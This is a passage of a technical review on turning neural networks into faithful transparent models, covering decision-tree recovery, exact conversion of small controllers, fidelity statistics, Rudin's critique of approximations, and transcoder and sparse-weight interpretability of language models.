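Suppose a network reads 1,000 yes-or-no features, but its output depends on only five of them. Those five can be found by querying the network. The search starts with two inputs that give different outputs, and changes half of the features on which they differ in one of them. The new input's output must differ from that of at least one of the original two, so the search continues between that pair. After about ten halvings, the two inputs differ in a single feature, and that feature affects the output. Repeating the search with inputs that agree on every feature found so far uncovers the others. A table with 32 rows, one for each setting of the five features, then gives the complete rule.

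This works for any architecture and recovers the rule exactly unless the search misses a feature, which is unlikely. Learning the same rule from noisy examples probably takes at least about $1{,}000^5$, or $10^{15}$, steps, according to a widely held conjecture.

The guarantee depends on the assumption that only five of the 1,000 features matter. If the network's output were different for a single combination of values of the other 995, the queries would almost certainly miss it.

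### Reading a tree's conditions from the hidden units

A decision tree is harder to recover, because the features that matter depend on the answers to earlier tests. Finding the smallest tree that fits a set of examples is NP-hard. For $d$ features and a tree with $s$ nodes, the fastest known approximate method takes about $d^{\log s}$ time and may return a tree with many more than $s$ nodes.

Querying the network helps, but the problem remains NP-hard if the inputs can have any distribution. When all combinations of yes-or-no inputs are equally likely, the best query-only method that Boix-Adserà cites is a 2022 algorithm by Blanc and colleagues. For a fixed error, its running time is roughly $d^2 \cdot s^{\log\log s}$, with an unspecified constant in the exponent. This is slightly slower than polynomial time (time bounded by a fixed power of the problem's size), because the exponent grows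 slowly with the tree's size, $s$.

Boix-Adserà's own algorithm reaches polynomial time by looking inside the network. Imagine a lender that records 100 yes-or-no facts about each applicant, and a network that has learned this rule:

- Does the applicant have a job?
  - Yes. Have they missed a payment? If yes, refuse. If no, approve.
  - No. Do they own a home? If yes, approve. If no, refuse.

Every point in this tree corresponds to an AND condition, such as "has a job and has not missed a payment". Let $\phi(x)$ be the list of values that the hidden units take for input $x$. The linear representation assumption is that for every condition $S$ in the tree there are weights $w_S$ with

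$$w_S \cdot \phi(x) = \text{AND}_S(x) \ \text{ for every } x, \qquad \|w_S\| \le \tau$$

where $\text{AND}_S(x)$ is 1 if $x$ meets the condition and 0 otherwise, and $\tau$ limits the size of the weights. For example, let $J$ be 1 for applicants with a job and $M$ be 1 for applicants who have missed a payment. A hidden unit that computes $\max(0,\ J - M)$ is 1 exactly when the applicant has a job and has not missed a payment. In a trained network, this information is more likely to be spread over many units, and the weights $w_S$ put it back together.

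The algorithm uses the assumption as follows:

1. It starts with the empty condition, which every applicant meets.
2. It extends each surviving condition by one more answer. The empty condition has 200 extensions, since each of the 100 facts can be true or false, and "has a job" has 198.
3. For each new condition, it tries to fit a weighted sum of the hidden units that predicts, on random inputs, whether the condition holds. This is called a linear probe. If no sum with small weights fits well, the algorithm drops the condition.
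4. It repeats steps 2 and 3 up to a chosen depth.
5. For each remaining condition, it uses the sample to estimate $v_S$, the share of all inputs that meet the condition and get output 1, minus the share that meet it and get output 0.
6. From the remaining conditions, it assembles the tree whose leaves have the largest total of $|v_S|$. It does this by dynamic programming, storing the best subtree of each size for each condition.

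The total in step 6 equals twice the tree's fidelity minus one, so the algorithm picks the tree that agrees best with the network. If all combinations of answers are equally common, each leaf of the lender's tree covers a quarter of the inputs, and the network gives the same output for every input in a leaf. The total is then 1 and the fidelity is 100%.

A greedy method would do worse here. As in the two-feature example in section 6, testing for a job first seems useless, so the method starts with missed payments or home ownership and needs five tests to reproduce the rule. Step 6 compares whole trees and finds the one with three tests.

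Step 3 keeps the search short. There are about 2.4 billion possible conditions with five answers about 100 facts, but a network cannot represent many of them with small weights. Boix-Adserà proves that the number of conditions with $k$ answers that can pass the probe is at most $2^{3k+4}\tau^2$ times the average of $\|\phi(x)\|^2$. This limit does not depend on the number of features.

### What the theorem guarantees

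Suppose the network computes a tree with $s$ nodes and depth $r$, and satisfies the assumption. If all combinations of yes-or-no inputs are equally likely, the algorithm finds a tree no larger than this one, with error at most $\epsilon$, in time polynomial in $s$, $1/\epsilon$, $\log(1/\delta)$, $\tau$, the number of features, the number of hidden units and the largest value of $\|\phi(x)\|$. For arbitrary input distributions, the time is also polynomial in $2^r$.

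The extra factor disappears for evenly spread inputs because few of them reach deep into the tree. Only one input in 131,072 follows any particular path of 17 tests, so for a tree with 1,000 nodes, the algorithm can ignore everything below that depth while affecting less than 1% of inputs. Under another distribution, most inputs might follow the deepest path. The extra factor is harmless in a balanced tree, where $2^r$ is about the number of leaves, but for a chain of 30 tests $2^r$ is about a billion.

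A tree with 99% fidelity is still not faithful, but when the features are yes-or-no, a small enough error can guarantee an exact match. If two trees of depth $r$ disagree on an input, they disagree on every input that gives the same answers along both paths. The two paths contain at most $2r$ tests, so the trees disagree on at least a fraction $1/4^r$ of all inputs, which is one in 1,024 for depth five. When all inputs are equally likely, an error below $1/4^r$ must therefore be zero. But requiring such a small error makes $1/\epsilon$ larger than $4^r$, so the running time is again exponential in the depth.

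### Experiments on networks that had learned a tree

Boix-Adserà generated five random trees for each depth from two to five, over 100 yes-or-no features. For each tree, he trained a five-layer network on examples labelled by that tree, using 100,000 examples for the shallower trees and a million for those of depth five. He then ran a simplified version of the algorithm, which kept a fixed number of the best-fitting conditions at each level.

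| Depth of tree | Conditions kept per level | Agreement with the original tree | Conditions probed | Share of all possible conditions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 10 | 87% to 100% | 4,090 | 0.3% |
| 3 | 50 | 100% | 18,341 | 1.4% |
| 4 | 10 | 74% to 88% | 6,023 | 0.009% |
| 4 | 200 | 100% | 93,519 | 0.15% |
| 5 | 10 | 69% to 81% | 7,930 | 0.0003% |
| 5 | 200 | 94% to 100% | 131,617 | 0.005% |
| 5 | 1,000 | 97% to 100% | 539,362 | 0.02% |

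Agreement is rounded to the nearest percent, so 100% does not prove the trees are identical. Still, the algorithm recovered nearly all the rules after probing a tiny fraction of the possible conditions. That would be very unlikely if the hidden units did not carry information about the conditions in the tree.

These networks were trained on data generated by a small tree, so the experiments don't show how often a small tree can represent what a network learns from medical or credit records. Boix-Adserà acknowledges that networks also learn functions that no small tree can represent, and hopes that the same approach will work for richer families of models.

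Even when a small tree exists, the network may not represent its conditions. The lender's rule can also be written as the five-test tree, which uses conditions such as "has not missed a payment and owns a home". A network could compute the rule that way, and its training does not guarantee that the conditions of the three-test tree can also be read from it using a weighted sum with small weights. Boix-Adserà cites many studies in which researchers could read high-level features from trained networks in this way, which makes it plausible that they could read the tree's conditions too. But they still need to check this for each new network and each new set of conditions.

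A failure is easy to notice, because one can measure the finished tree's fidelity on new inputs or check it with a solver, as in section 5. However, a poor result does not show whether no small tree is faithful to the network or whether one exists but the probes could not find its conditions.

### A short rule that becomes a huge tree

Some simple procedures cannot be written as a small decision tree because they repeat a step. *Towards Distillation Guarantees under Algorithmic Alignment for Combinatorial Optimization* (Le and Weber, 2026) extends the theory to such procedures on graphs, which are sets of points with links between some of them. Its method converts a network into a graph neural network, a model in which every point repeatedly updates its value from the values of its neighbours. In this version, each value is a single bit and a small decision tree computes the updates.

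One example is the task of determining whether a path of at most two links connects the first point to the last. The procedure starts by marking the first point, then applies a short rule twice. Each time, the rule marks every point that has a marked neighbour and keeps the earlier marks. The answer is yes if the last point ends up marked.

A single decision tree that tests one link at a time needs exponentially many leaves for this task. Consider graphs in which the first and last points have no direct link, and every other point is linked to exactly one of them. The correct answer for these graphs is always no. To establish that, the tree must test the one missing link between each of the other points and the first or last point. Those tests identify the graph, so each graph needs its own leaf. With 50 points, there are $2^{48}$ such graphs, or about 280 trillion.

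The loop is a transparent model that anyone can follow, but it is difficult to recover from a network. Le and Weber assume that the hidden units linearly represent the result of running the whole loop with each AND condition as its rule. Their algorithm's running time is then polynomial in quantities that include $s^n$ and $2^{nrl}$, for $n$ points, $l$ rounds and an updating tree with $s$ nodes and depth $r$. They state that this is efficient only if the number of points and rounds is fixed and the tree is shallow. The user must also know in advance that the network has learned a loop of this kind, and how many rounds it has.

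Their experiments used graphs of six points, six rounds and a separate random tree for each point. Even at depth two, $2^{nrl}$ is $2^{72}$, so they ran a heuristic version. The recovered models agreed with the network on about 75% of inputs for depth two, 90% for depth three, 65% to 70% for depth four and 74% for depth five. In one depth-two run, the program probed every candidate condition, so skipped conditions did not cause the low agreement in that run.

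The probes also give the assumption little support. Limiting the size of the weights, as the theorem requires, made the error of the fit about four to nine times larger. So these networks do not seem to have met the theorem's conditions for recovery.

### Controllers with two or four inputs

No assumption about hidden structure is needed if the exact conversion from section 3 is small enough to carry out. Chang, Dahlin and colleagues (2023), in *Exact and Cost-Effective Automated Transformation of Neural Network Controllers*, did this for controllers, which read the state of a machine and choose an action. They used two standard simulated tasks. In MountainCar, the controller receives the position and velocity of a car with a weak engine, and accelerates left, accelerates right or idles to get it out of a valley. In CartPole, the controller receives four numbers and pushes a cart left or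 right to keep a pole upright.

Their algorithm builds an oblique tree from the root down. At each branch, it uses linear programming to find a hidden unit to test, one that is on for some of the inputs reaching that branch and off for others. When no such unit remains, it compares the outputs, because the controller takes the action with the highest output. The tree leaves out impossible activation patterns but still has a path for every possible input, which RENTT did not guarantee (section 3).

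Chang and colleagues illustrate this with a network that has one hidden unit, $\max(0, v)$, where $v$ is one of the inputs. The outputs for its three actions are 0.001, 0 and $\max(0, v)$. The tree tests whether $v > 0$ and then whether $v > 0.001$. It chooses the third action if both hold and the first action otherwise. The second action appears in none of the tree's three leaves, so it is obvious that the network never takes it.

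The size of these trees depends heavily on the number of inputs. With two inputs, the formula in section 4 gives a limit of 529 regions for a layer of 32 units, and a second such layer can divide each of those into at most 529 again. A MountainCar controller with these two layers therefore has at most 529 × 529 = 279,841 regions, although it has $2^{64}$, or about $1.8 \times 10^{19}$, possible activation patterns. For a CartPole controller, which has four inputs and two layers of eight units, the limit is 163 × 163 = 26,569 regions, out of 65,536 patterns. For a fixed number of inputs and layers, the limit grows as a fixed power of the width, but each additional input raises that power.

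Chang and colleagues converted every controller in less than a minute. They propose keeping the network to run the machine and using the tree for proofs about it. For MountainCar, proving that the car reaches the top from any starting point in a small interval was up to 21 times faster with the tree than with the network. For CartPole, the speed-up was at most a factor of two.

Even tiny controllers can be hard to verify over many steps, because the solver also has to track the car's motion. When the solver handled all the steps at once, verifying a controller with a single hidden unit took over 60,000 seconds for anything beyond 38 steps. Verifying its three-leaf tree exceeded the same time beyond 64 steps.

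### Control programs from six hidden units

*Synthesizing Programmatic Policies with Actor-Critic Algorithms and ReLU Networks* (Orfanos and Lelis, 2023) uses the same equivalence to rewrite a very small trained network as a control program made of if-then-else tests and linear formulas. Other methods search for such programs directly, often with a trained network as a guide.

Actor-critic training helps keep the network small. It trains an actor, which chooses actions, and a critic, which estimates how good they are. Only the actor is needed after training, so the critic can be any size. In most of the tasks tested, the critic had two layers of 256 units, while the actor had six hidden units, which gives an exact tree with at most 64 leaves.

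They tested these trees on eight simulated control tasks, most of which involve moving a jointed body. They also trained actors with 32 hidden units, whose full trees would have over four billion paths, so they kept only the paths each actor used when it ran. The table compares the average rewards, where higher is better, with those of the best of four other methods for each task.

| Task | Best of four other methods | Six units, exact tree | 32 units, pruned tree | Paths in the pruned tree (approximate) |
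|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reacher | −4.2 | −4.8 | −3.7 | 500 |
| Walker2D | 5,178 | 4,797 | 5,238 | 340 |
| Hopper | 3,535 | 3,715 | 3,749 | 680 |
| HalfCheetah | 10,773 | 7,741 | 11,428 | 2,000 |
| Ant | 5,680 | 4,263 | 5,665 | 2,200 |
| Swimmer | 363 | 366 | 271 | 190 |
| BipedalWalker | 301 | 297 | 301 | 5,000 |
| Pendulum | −145 | −137 | −142 | 260 |

The exact trees beat all four other methods on three tasks and came close on BipedalWalker, but were far behind on HalfCheetah and Ant. The larger actors did much better on those two, but their trees had paths removed and so are no longer faithful. These trees also have hundreds or thousands of paths, and each test can combine all the machine's sensor readings. Orfanos and Lelis suggest a training penalty that pushes weights to zero so that each test uses fewer readings, but this works well only with a single hidden layer. They did not check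 whether people can follow the programs.

One of Orfanos and Lelis's programs is readable. For a version of the mountain-car task with continuous acceleration, a single hidden unit was enough, so the exact program has one test and two formulas. Velocity outweighs everything else in the test, and they simplified the program by hand to "if the car is moving left, accelerate left; otherwise, accelerate right". The exact program scored 92.8 and the simplified one 92.2, where 90 counts as solving the task. However, the simplified program can choose a different action from the network when the car is almost still.

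### Binarised networks and decision diagrams

In a binarised network, every weight and every hidden unit's output is either 1 or −1. If the inputs are yes-or-no answers coded the same way, each unit in the first layer takes a majority vote of the answers, with some reversed. A decision diagram can represent a majority vote compactly, as section 4 showed, because it only needs to track the running count.

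Suppose a network takes three answers, $x_1, x_2, x_3$, and has two hidden units. The first unit is on when $x_1 + x_2 + x_3 > 0$ and the second when $x_1 - x_2 - x_3 > 0$. The network outputs "yes" if both units are on and "no" otherwise. If $x_1$ is "no", the first unit is on only when the other two answers are both "yes", and the second only when both are "no", so the output is "no". If $x_1$ is "yes", the first unit is on when at least one of the other two answers is "yes", and the second when at least one is "no". The network therefore outputs "yes" exactly when $x_1$ is "yes" and the other two answers differ, a rule that needs four tests in a diagram.

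The same idea works for larger networks. The diagram reads the answers in order and keeps a running total for each of the $k$ units in the first hidden layer. After $i$ answers, each total has at most $i+1$ possible values, so there are at most $(i+1)^k$ combinations, and branches with the same combination can merge. Later layers add no tests, because their values follow from the first layer. For $n$ answers, the diagram therefore needs at most

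$$1^k + 2^k + \dots + n^k$$

tests. With 20 answers, this is 2,870 tests for two first-layer units and 44,100 for three, however many layers follow. Nobody would want to read 44,100 tests, but a program can go through them once and count exactly how many of the million possible inputs get each output.

With ordinary real-valued weights, the branches may never merge, because the total can take $2^i$ different values after $i$ answers. Binarised networks also become unmanageable as they grow. For a black-and-white image of 784 pixels and five units in the first layer, the limit is about $4 \times 10^{16}$ tests.

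Exact conversion stays manageable in these cases because few inputs limit the number of regions, few units limit the number of activation patterns, or discrete values let branches merge. One can check for each of these conditions before starting. A network with 20 continuous inputs and one layer of 100 ordinary ReLU units meets none of them and can have up to about $7 \times 10^{20}$ regions. Such a network may still have a small and faithful model if it has learned a simple function, but usually the only way to find out is to look for one.

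## What can an approximate model be trusted for?

A high fidelity score is good evidence that a surrogate will usually agree with the network on inputs like those in the test, but it doesn't identify the inputs on which they differ. Such a surrogate may be good enough for a lender who wants to predict how many applications its network will approve next month. It is much less useful to an applicant who wants to know why the network refused her, because her application might be one on which the two models differ.

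### What a fidelity score proves

Suppose a surrogate disagrees with the network on a share $p$ of all inputs. The chance that $n$ independent test inputs show no disagreement is $(1-p)^n$. With $p$ at 0.1% and 3,000 test inputs, this is

$$0.999^{3000} \approx 0.05$$

If an approximate model disagreed with the network on 0.1% or more of inputs, a test on 3,000 random inputs would find no disagreement at most 5% of the time. A tester who finds none can therefore say with 95% confidence that the disagreement rate is below about 0.1%. For a test on $n$ inputs, the limit is roughly $3/n$, which statisticians call the rule of three. Getting the limit down to one in a million takes about three million inputs.

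The limit is higher if the test finds disagreements. The one-test tree in section 1 disagreed with the lender's network on 10 of 1,000 applicants. If those applicants were a random sample not used to build the tree, the true disagreement rate could be as high as 1.7% at the same level of confidence.

The calculation also assumes that the tester has only one surrogate to test. If a developer builds 100 surrogates that each disagree with the network on 0.15% of inputs, and tests each one on 3,000 new inputs, the chance that at least one shows no disagreements is about 67%. The developer could then publish that one with the false claim that it disagrees on less than 0.1% of inputs.

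The limit applies only to inputs from the same distribution as the test inputs. A network can easily label millions of made-up cases, but a limit calculated from them doesn't cover real ones. Real cases are harder to get, and they may change from year to year, so a limit calculated from this year's cases may not hold next year.

### Disagreements on rare inputs

Suppose a hospital uses a neural network to decide which patients need a doctor immediately. One patient in 5,000 has a dangerous heart condition, which the network detects from an unusual combination of readings. A surrogate tree that lacks this rule agrees with the network on every other patient but sends all the patients with the condition to the waiting room.

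The tree's fidelity is 99.98%, but it is wrong about all 20 patients a year who have the heart condition. A random test of 3,000 patients has a 55% chance of including none with the condition. The tester would then find no disagreement and correctly conclude that the disagreement rate is below 0.1%. Among 100,000 patients a year, that limit allows up to 100 disagreements, so it doesn't rule out the 20 errors.

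Testing patients with the condition separately would expose the problem. But the tester has to know to check that group, and someone who relies on the tree to learn what the network does may never think of it. Large samples of rare groups are also hard to collect. To show that the tree's output differs from the network's for less than 1% of patients with the condition, the tester would need about 300 of them, which means searching the records of around 1.5 million patients.

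### Rudin's objection

Rudin (2018), in *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions*, argues that nobody should rely on such approximations for decisions such as parole or medical treatment. An explanation that agrees with the original model 90% of the time is wrong about the model 10% of the time. A judge who reads one explanation can't tell whether it is wrong, and so can't trust either the explanation or the model. *The Secrets of Machine Learning* argues that even one false positive or false negative could be too many in high-stakes decisions.

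Rudin also argues that an explanation can never have perfect fidelity, because the original model would then be interpretable and nobody would need the explanation. The exact trees in section 2 show that this is too strong, since a forest can be hard to read and still have a 37-leaf tree that matches it exactly. But her practical point still holds, because anyone who has such a tree can use it in place of the forest.

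Rudin's second complaint is that a surrogate can match a model's outputs while using different features. COMPAS is a proprietary tool that American courts use to predict reoffending. The news organisation ProPublica fitted a linear model to its scores, found that the linear model depended on race, and alleged that COMPAS did too. Rudin replies that COMPAS seems to be non-linear and may not depend on race except through its correlation with age and criminal history. A surrogate that leaves out the non-linear effect of age may use race to compensate. ProPublica therefore could not establish how COMPAS works from its linear model, though COMPAS may still be unfair.

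A surrogate also leaves the original model in use, with its practical faults. COMPAS, for example, needs more than 130 entries per person. Rudin points out that if clerks mistype 1% of entries, more than half of the forms will contain an error. A readable imitation of COMPAS would not prevent these errors, because clerks would still have to fill in the same forms.

Cynthia Rudin's alternative is to train a transparent model from the start. One of her examples, a list of three rules based only on age and number of past crimes, predicts reoffending as accurately as COMPAS. She calls it a myth that accuracy always requires complexity, particularly when the data are tables of meaningful features. When she worked on predicting failures in New York's electrical grid, the algorithms differed in performance by at most 1% on a fixed dataset. Being able to read the models helped the team find errors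 in the data, and correcting those errors improved the predictions more than changing the algorithm did.

### Replies to the objection

The case for transparent models is weaker for images and language. Rudin accepts that deep learning brings major gains in computer vision, though she thinks researchers can build some forms of interpretability into such models without losing accuracy. When the soft trees in section 6 learned from the true labels, they were nearly five percentage points less accurate than a network on handwritten digits, which are among the easiest images to classify. For language, nobody has found a short list of rules that can generate a paragraph. If a hospital or court is going to use a neural network anyway, an imperfect explanation of it may be better than none.

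An approximation can also suggest what to test on the original. Someone who notices that the lender's one-test tree ignores debt can run the network on the same income with different debts and find that debt does matter. That finding is about the network itself, so it holds however poor the tree is. Rudin suggests calling approximations "summaries of predictions", a name that suits this use well. But testing the original requires access to it, which outsiders often lack when the tool is proprietary. Testers also have to ask the right question, and a surrogate that leaves out a feature contains nothing to prompt a question about it.

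A guarantee for part of the input space more directly answers Rudin's worry that nobody can tell which explanations are wrong. With the pruned forests of Yajima and Matsui in section 2, the lender knows which applicants the guarantee covers and can consult the original forest for the rest. A guarantee with a tolerance, as in section 5, works similarly but does not cover close calls.

### Simplified models on unfamiliar inputs

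Friedman, Lampinen and colleagues (2023), in *Interpretability Illusions in the Generalization of Simplified Models*, tested whether simplified versions of a network still match it on new kinds of input. They used small transformers, the type of network behind current language models. A transformer reads a sequence of tokens, which are usually words or parts of words. Its attention layers let each position draw information from earlier ones. The network computes a list of numbers called a query for the current position and compares it with another list, called a key, for each earlier position to determine which ones matter.

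The main task was to close brackets correctly. After "( [ ] {", for example, the next closing bracket has to be "}". The training data had 20 types of bracket, nested up to ten deep. In Friedman and colleagues' tests, the networks were perfect on familiar arrangements of opening and closing brackets with different bracket types, nearly perfect on new arrangements, and about 75% accurate on deeper nesting.

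They simplified the second attention layer in three ways:

- They kept only the few directions in which the queries and keys varied most.
- They sorted the queries and keys into clusters and replaced each with the centre of its cluster.
- They made each position draw on only the single earlier position with the highest score.

Friedman and colleagues fitted the first two simplifications, which depend on data, to 1,000 training sequences. With only four directions left, the simplified network made the same prediction as the original on nearly 100% of familiar arrangements. On new arrangements, its predictions differed considerably from the original's, which were almost always right. Anyone who studied only the simplified network would have underestimated how well the original generalises.

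The third simplification failed in the opposite direction. It matched the original on new arrangements but was slightly more accurate on deeper nesting, so it made the original look better than it was. This simplification doesn't depend on any data, so fitting to familiar examples can't fully explain such failures.

Friedman and colleagues suggest that, in the versions that did depend on data, the strongest directions captured coarse information, such as whether a bracket was at an odd or even depth. This information may be enough for familiar sequences, but unfamiliar ones need finer distinctions that account for little of the variation in the training data.

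Friedman and colleagues found a similar gap in larger transformers that predicted the next character of computer code. The networks were trained on Java, and their simplified versions agreed with the originals less often on other programming languages, though deeper nesting within Java made no clear difference. The gap was largest when the network had to repeat a name from earlier in the code. Simplifying one attention component reduced agreement on such names to 75% in Java and as little as 61% in other languages, even counting only characters that the original predicted correctly. These were still small networks, and the researchers simplified one component at a time. They expect that simplifying several at once could make the gaps larger.

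An imperfect account can still predict behaviour on new inputs. *Can Interpretation Predict Behavior on Unseen Data?* (2025) trained 270 models to classify strings of parentheses. On unfamiliar strings, different groups of models followed different rules, and a model's internal activity on familiar strings helped predict which rule it would follow. The internal patterns were predictive even when they did not cause the behaviour. The prediction relied on comparing many models trained on the same task, which is rarely possible for large language models.

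### Replacement models for language models

Nobody tries to build an exact transparent equivalent of a large language model. Researchers instead replace some of its parts with approximations that are easier to read, and keep track of the error. In the best-known example, *Circuit Tracing* (Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues at the AI company Anthropic, 2025) replaces the layers between a transformer's attention layers. These are ordinary layers of hidden units, like those in earlier sections. Their units are hard to interpret because a single unit often responds to many unrelated things.

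The replacement, called a transcoder, has far more units than the original layer, but only a few are active at a time. Researchers call these units features, in a different sense from the input features of earlier sections. Many of them respond to something a person can name, such as the city of Copenhagen. In the version that Ameisen and colleagues used, a feature reads from one layer and can contribute to the output of that layer and every later one. If $a^{k}$ is the list of feature activities at layer $k$, the approximate output of layer $\ell$ is

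$$\hat{y}^{\ell} = \sum_{k=1}^{\ell} W^{k \to \ell}\, a^{k}$$

Training adjusts the weights $W$ and the features to bring $\hat{y}^{\ell}$ close to the original output $y^{\ell}$, with a penalty for having many active features.

The largest transcoder for Claude 3.5 Haiku, one of Anthropic's commercial models, had 30 million features, about 235 of them active per token. Its reconstruction error was 21.7%. A transcoder with ten million features for a smaller, 18-layer research model had an error of 11.5%. When Ameisen and colleagues ran this smaller model with the replacement layers, its most likely next token matched the original's in 50% of cases. They excluded tokens that the original got wrong or predicted with more than 80% confidence, so agreement on ordinary text would be higher.

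### The error term

For a closer match, Ameisen and colleagues build a separate "local" replacement model for each prompt. They run the original on the prompt, record the difference $y^{\ell} - \hat{y}^{\ell}$ at every layer and position, and add it back as a constant. They also fix the attention patterns at their values in the original. The local model then gives exactly the same output as the original on that prompt.

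The local model's exact match on one input is little evidence that it will be accurate on others. Suppose a layer's true output is 10 and the features give 8.5. The local model adds the missing 1.5 to get 10. If a researcher then changes an earlier feature so that the real layer would output 14 and the features give 11, the local model still adds 1.5 and outputs 12.5 instead of 14. Ameisen and colleagues compare the local model to a Taylor approximation, which matches a curve at one point and drifts away from it elsewhere.

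Ameisen and colleagues use the local model to draw a graph of how features influenced one another and the output. The errors appear in the graph as unexplained nodes. In one example, 61% of the influence on the output came from the prompt through features, and the rest came from error nodes. Using a separate transcoder for each layer reduced the share from the prompt to 37%. Even after they remove the less important parts, a graph often has hundreds of nodes and tens of thousands of connections, and it covers only one prompt.

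The researchers treat these graphs as hypotheses and test them by changing features in the original model. One layer after a change, its effects in the local and original models pointed in similar directions, with a cosine similarity of about 0.8 (1 means identical directions). The differences grew over later layers.

### How much behaviour the replacements recover

Later figures are often higher, but they come from easier or different tests. *What Happens Inside Agent Memory?* (2026) reports that a replacement for a 0.6-billion-parameter model matched the original's most likely token 98.7% of the time. The test used 50 prompts for each stage of the paper's own tasks. By the calculation at the start of this section, even a perfect score on 50 prompts would be consistent with a disagreement rate of almost 6%.

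*Transcoder Adapters for Reasoning-Model Diffing* (2026) uses transcoders more narrowly, to capture what changes when developers train a base language model to reason. The base model's most likely token already matched the reasoning model's in most cases, differing in 39.2%. Adding the transcoders' features reduced that figure to between 9.2% and 13.6%.

Shabalin and Piotrowski (2026), in *Comparing Sparsified MLPs and Transcoders*, question whether transcoders are the best replacement. They kept only the most active of a layer's original units and trained a small linear correction for the output. This model predicted the original's next-token probabilities better than one built with transcoders, even though it reconstructed the layers' outputs less accurately. Some of what transcoders learn therefore improves the reconstruction without affecting the model's behaviour. Many transcoder features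 were near-copies of single original units. The others varied more between training runs, so an explanation that relies on them may partly reflect chance.

### Where the replacements fail

Ameisen and colleagues list many limits of their method. Because they fix the attention patterns, their graphs can't show why the model attended to one place and not another. For example, they asked Claude 3.5 Haiku what year the Second World War ended, with 1945 as option B. The graph traced the answer "B" back to the "B" in the question, but didn't show how the model picked the right year.

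In another example, a user disguised a request for malware with scrambled spelling and capital letters, and the model refused. Almost all the graph's nodes for the scrambled text were error nodes, so the graph could not show what led to the refusal. Prompts like this are rare in training data but important for safety, like the heart patients in the hospital example.

Ameisen and colleagues add that even a transcoder with no error on its training data might compute a different function and fail on other inputs. *Geometry-Adaptive Explainer for Faithful Dictionary-Based Interpretability under Distribution Shift* (2026) measured how much worse transcoders get on new data in two small language models, GPT-2 Small and Pythia-1.4B. The loss was smallest for text from a different period and larger for text from a different domain or text designed to cause trouble. The paper also proves that the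 loss, by its own measure, is at most

$$\frac{2}{\gamma}\,\lVert M_{\text{new}} - M_{\text{old}} \rVert$$

where each $M$ summarises how the model's internal activities vary together on one set of data, and $\gamma$ depends only on the old data. This gives a guarantee within a tolerance, but computing it requires a sample of the new data, so it can't cover inputs that nobody has anticipated.

A transcoder can also get every output right by the wrong steps. *Cross-Layer Transcoders are incentivized to learn Unfaithful Circuits* (2026) demonstrates this on a hand-built network with four true-or-false inputs. The first layer computes whether exactly one of $a$ and $b$ is true, and whether exactly one of $c$ and $d$ is. The second layer checks whether both conditions hold. A cross-layer transcoder reproduced the outputs perfectly on all 16 input combinations without using any second-layer features.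 Its first-layer features acted as a lookup table and wrote the final answer directly. Training encourages this shortcut because the penalty increases less when an active feature writes to another layer than when a new feature becomes active.

The resulting graph wrongly shows the second layer working without the first layer's results. In the real network, cutting the connection between the layers breaks the calculation. The paper also reports signs of the same shortcut in language models. In Gemma 2, a small model from Google, nearly all the influence in the cross-layer graphs came from the first two layers, while in graphs made with a separate transcoder for each layer it was spread evenly. This evidence is indirect because nobody knows the true steps in those models.

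### Training with sparse weights

Another approach, closer to what Rudin recommends, is to train a language model that is easier to read. Gao, Rajaram and colleagues at OpenAI did this in *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits* (2025) by setting most of a transformer's weights to zero after each training step, keeping only the largest. In their sparsest models, only about one weight in 1,000 was nonzero. Each unit then has few connections for a person to follow.

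Researchers trained sparse models on Python code and tested them on 20 simple tasks, such as choosing whether to close a string with a single or double quotation mark. For each task, they searched for the smallest part of the network, or circuit, that could still do the task when they held everything else at its average value. These circuits were about one-sixteenth the size of those in ordinary, "dense" models that predicted code equally well.

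The circuit for quotation marks has 12 nodes and nine connections. One unit detects the opening quotation mark, and another records its type. An attention component then finds the opening mark and copies its type to the end of the string.

Another circuit determines whether the model closes a list with one bracket or two. It measures how deeply the list is nested by averaging a signal from the opening brackets over all the preceding text. Gao and colleagues predicted that a very long list would dilute this average and make the model close a nested list with only one bracket. The complete model and dense models of similar ability both made this mistake. Here, unlike in the experiments of Friedman and colleagues, a simplified account correctly predicted a failure on unfamiliar inputs.

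Individual weights may also be interpretable outside such circuits. *Individual Parameters in Weight-Sparse Transformers Appear Interpretable* (2026) found that a substantial share of the non-zero weights in these models could be explained individually, a far larger share than in dense models.

The main disadvantage is the computing power required. Gao and colleagues say that sparse models need 100 to 1,000 times as much as dense ones of similar ability, and are unlikely ever to match the most capable models. They also warn that circuits for complex behaviour could be extremely large, and that capable models may do some things in ways that have no simple description.

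To study existing dense models, researchers trained a sparse model alongside a dense one, with "bridges" that translate the internal activity of one into that of the other. When they changed the sparse model's record of a quotation mark from double to single and translated the change through a bridge to the dense model, the dense model became much more likely to output a single mark. A second test, on whether a line of code should end in a colon, showed a weaker effect. The researchers describe these results as preliminary.

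Drori (2026), in *Weight Sparse Circuits May Be Interpretable Yet Unfaithful*, repeated the main experiment on English sentences and also found that sparse models usually had smaller circuits. But the search could find circuits for behaviour that the model didn't have. Drori made up a nonsense task where the right next word was "is" after a man's name and "when" after a woman's. The search found a circuit of about 30 nodes that did this with over 95% accuracy, while the circuit for choosing "he" or "she" had about ten nodes.

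Drori also tested sentences like "when Leo was at the store, Mia urged him", where the pronoun refers to the first person. The search used only sentences with one man and one woman, so a circuit could succeed by choosing the pronoun opposite in gender to the second name. The complete model was right 89% of the time on such sentences and 81% of the time when both people had the same gender, so it couldn't have been relying on that method. Yet many of the 77 circuits that passed the search gave almost no probability to the right pronoun when the genders matched.

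Drori blames the search method rather than sparse training. Drori also set the deleted units to zero, whereas Gao and colleagues held them at their averages, and this change may be part of the problem. Holding units at their averages usually gives larger circuits, but Drori suggests that those circuits may be more accurate.
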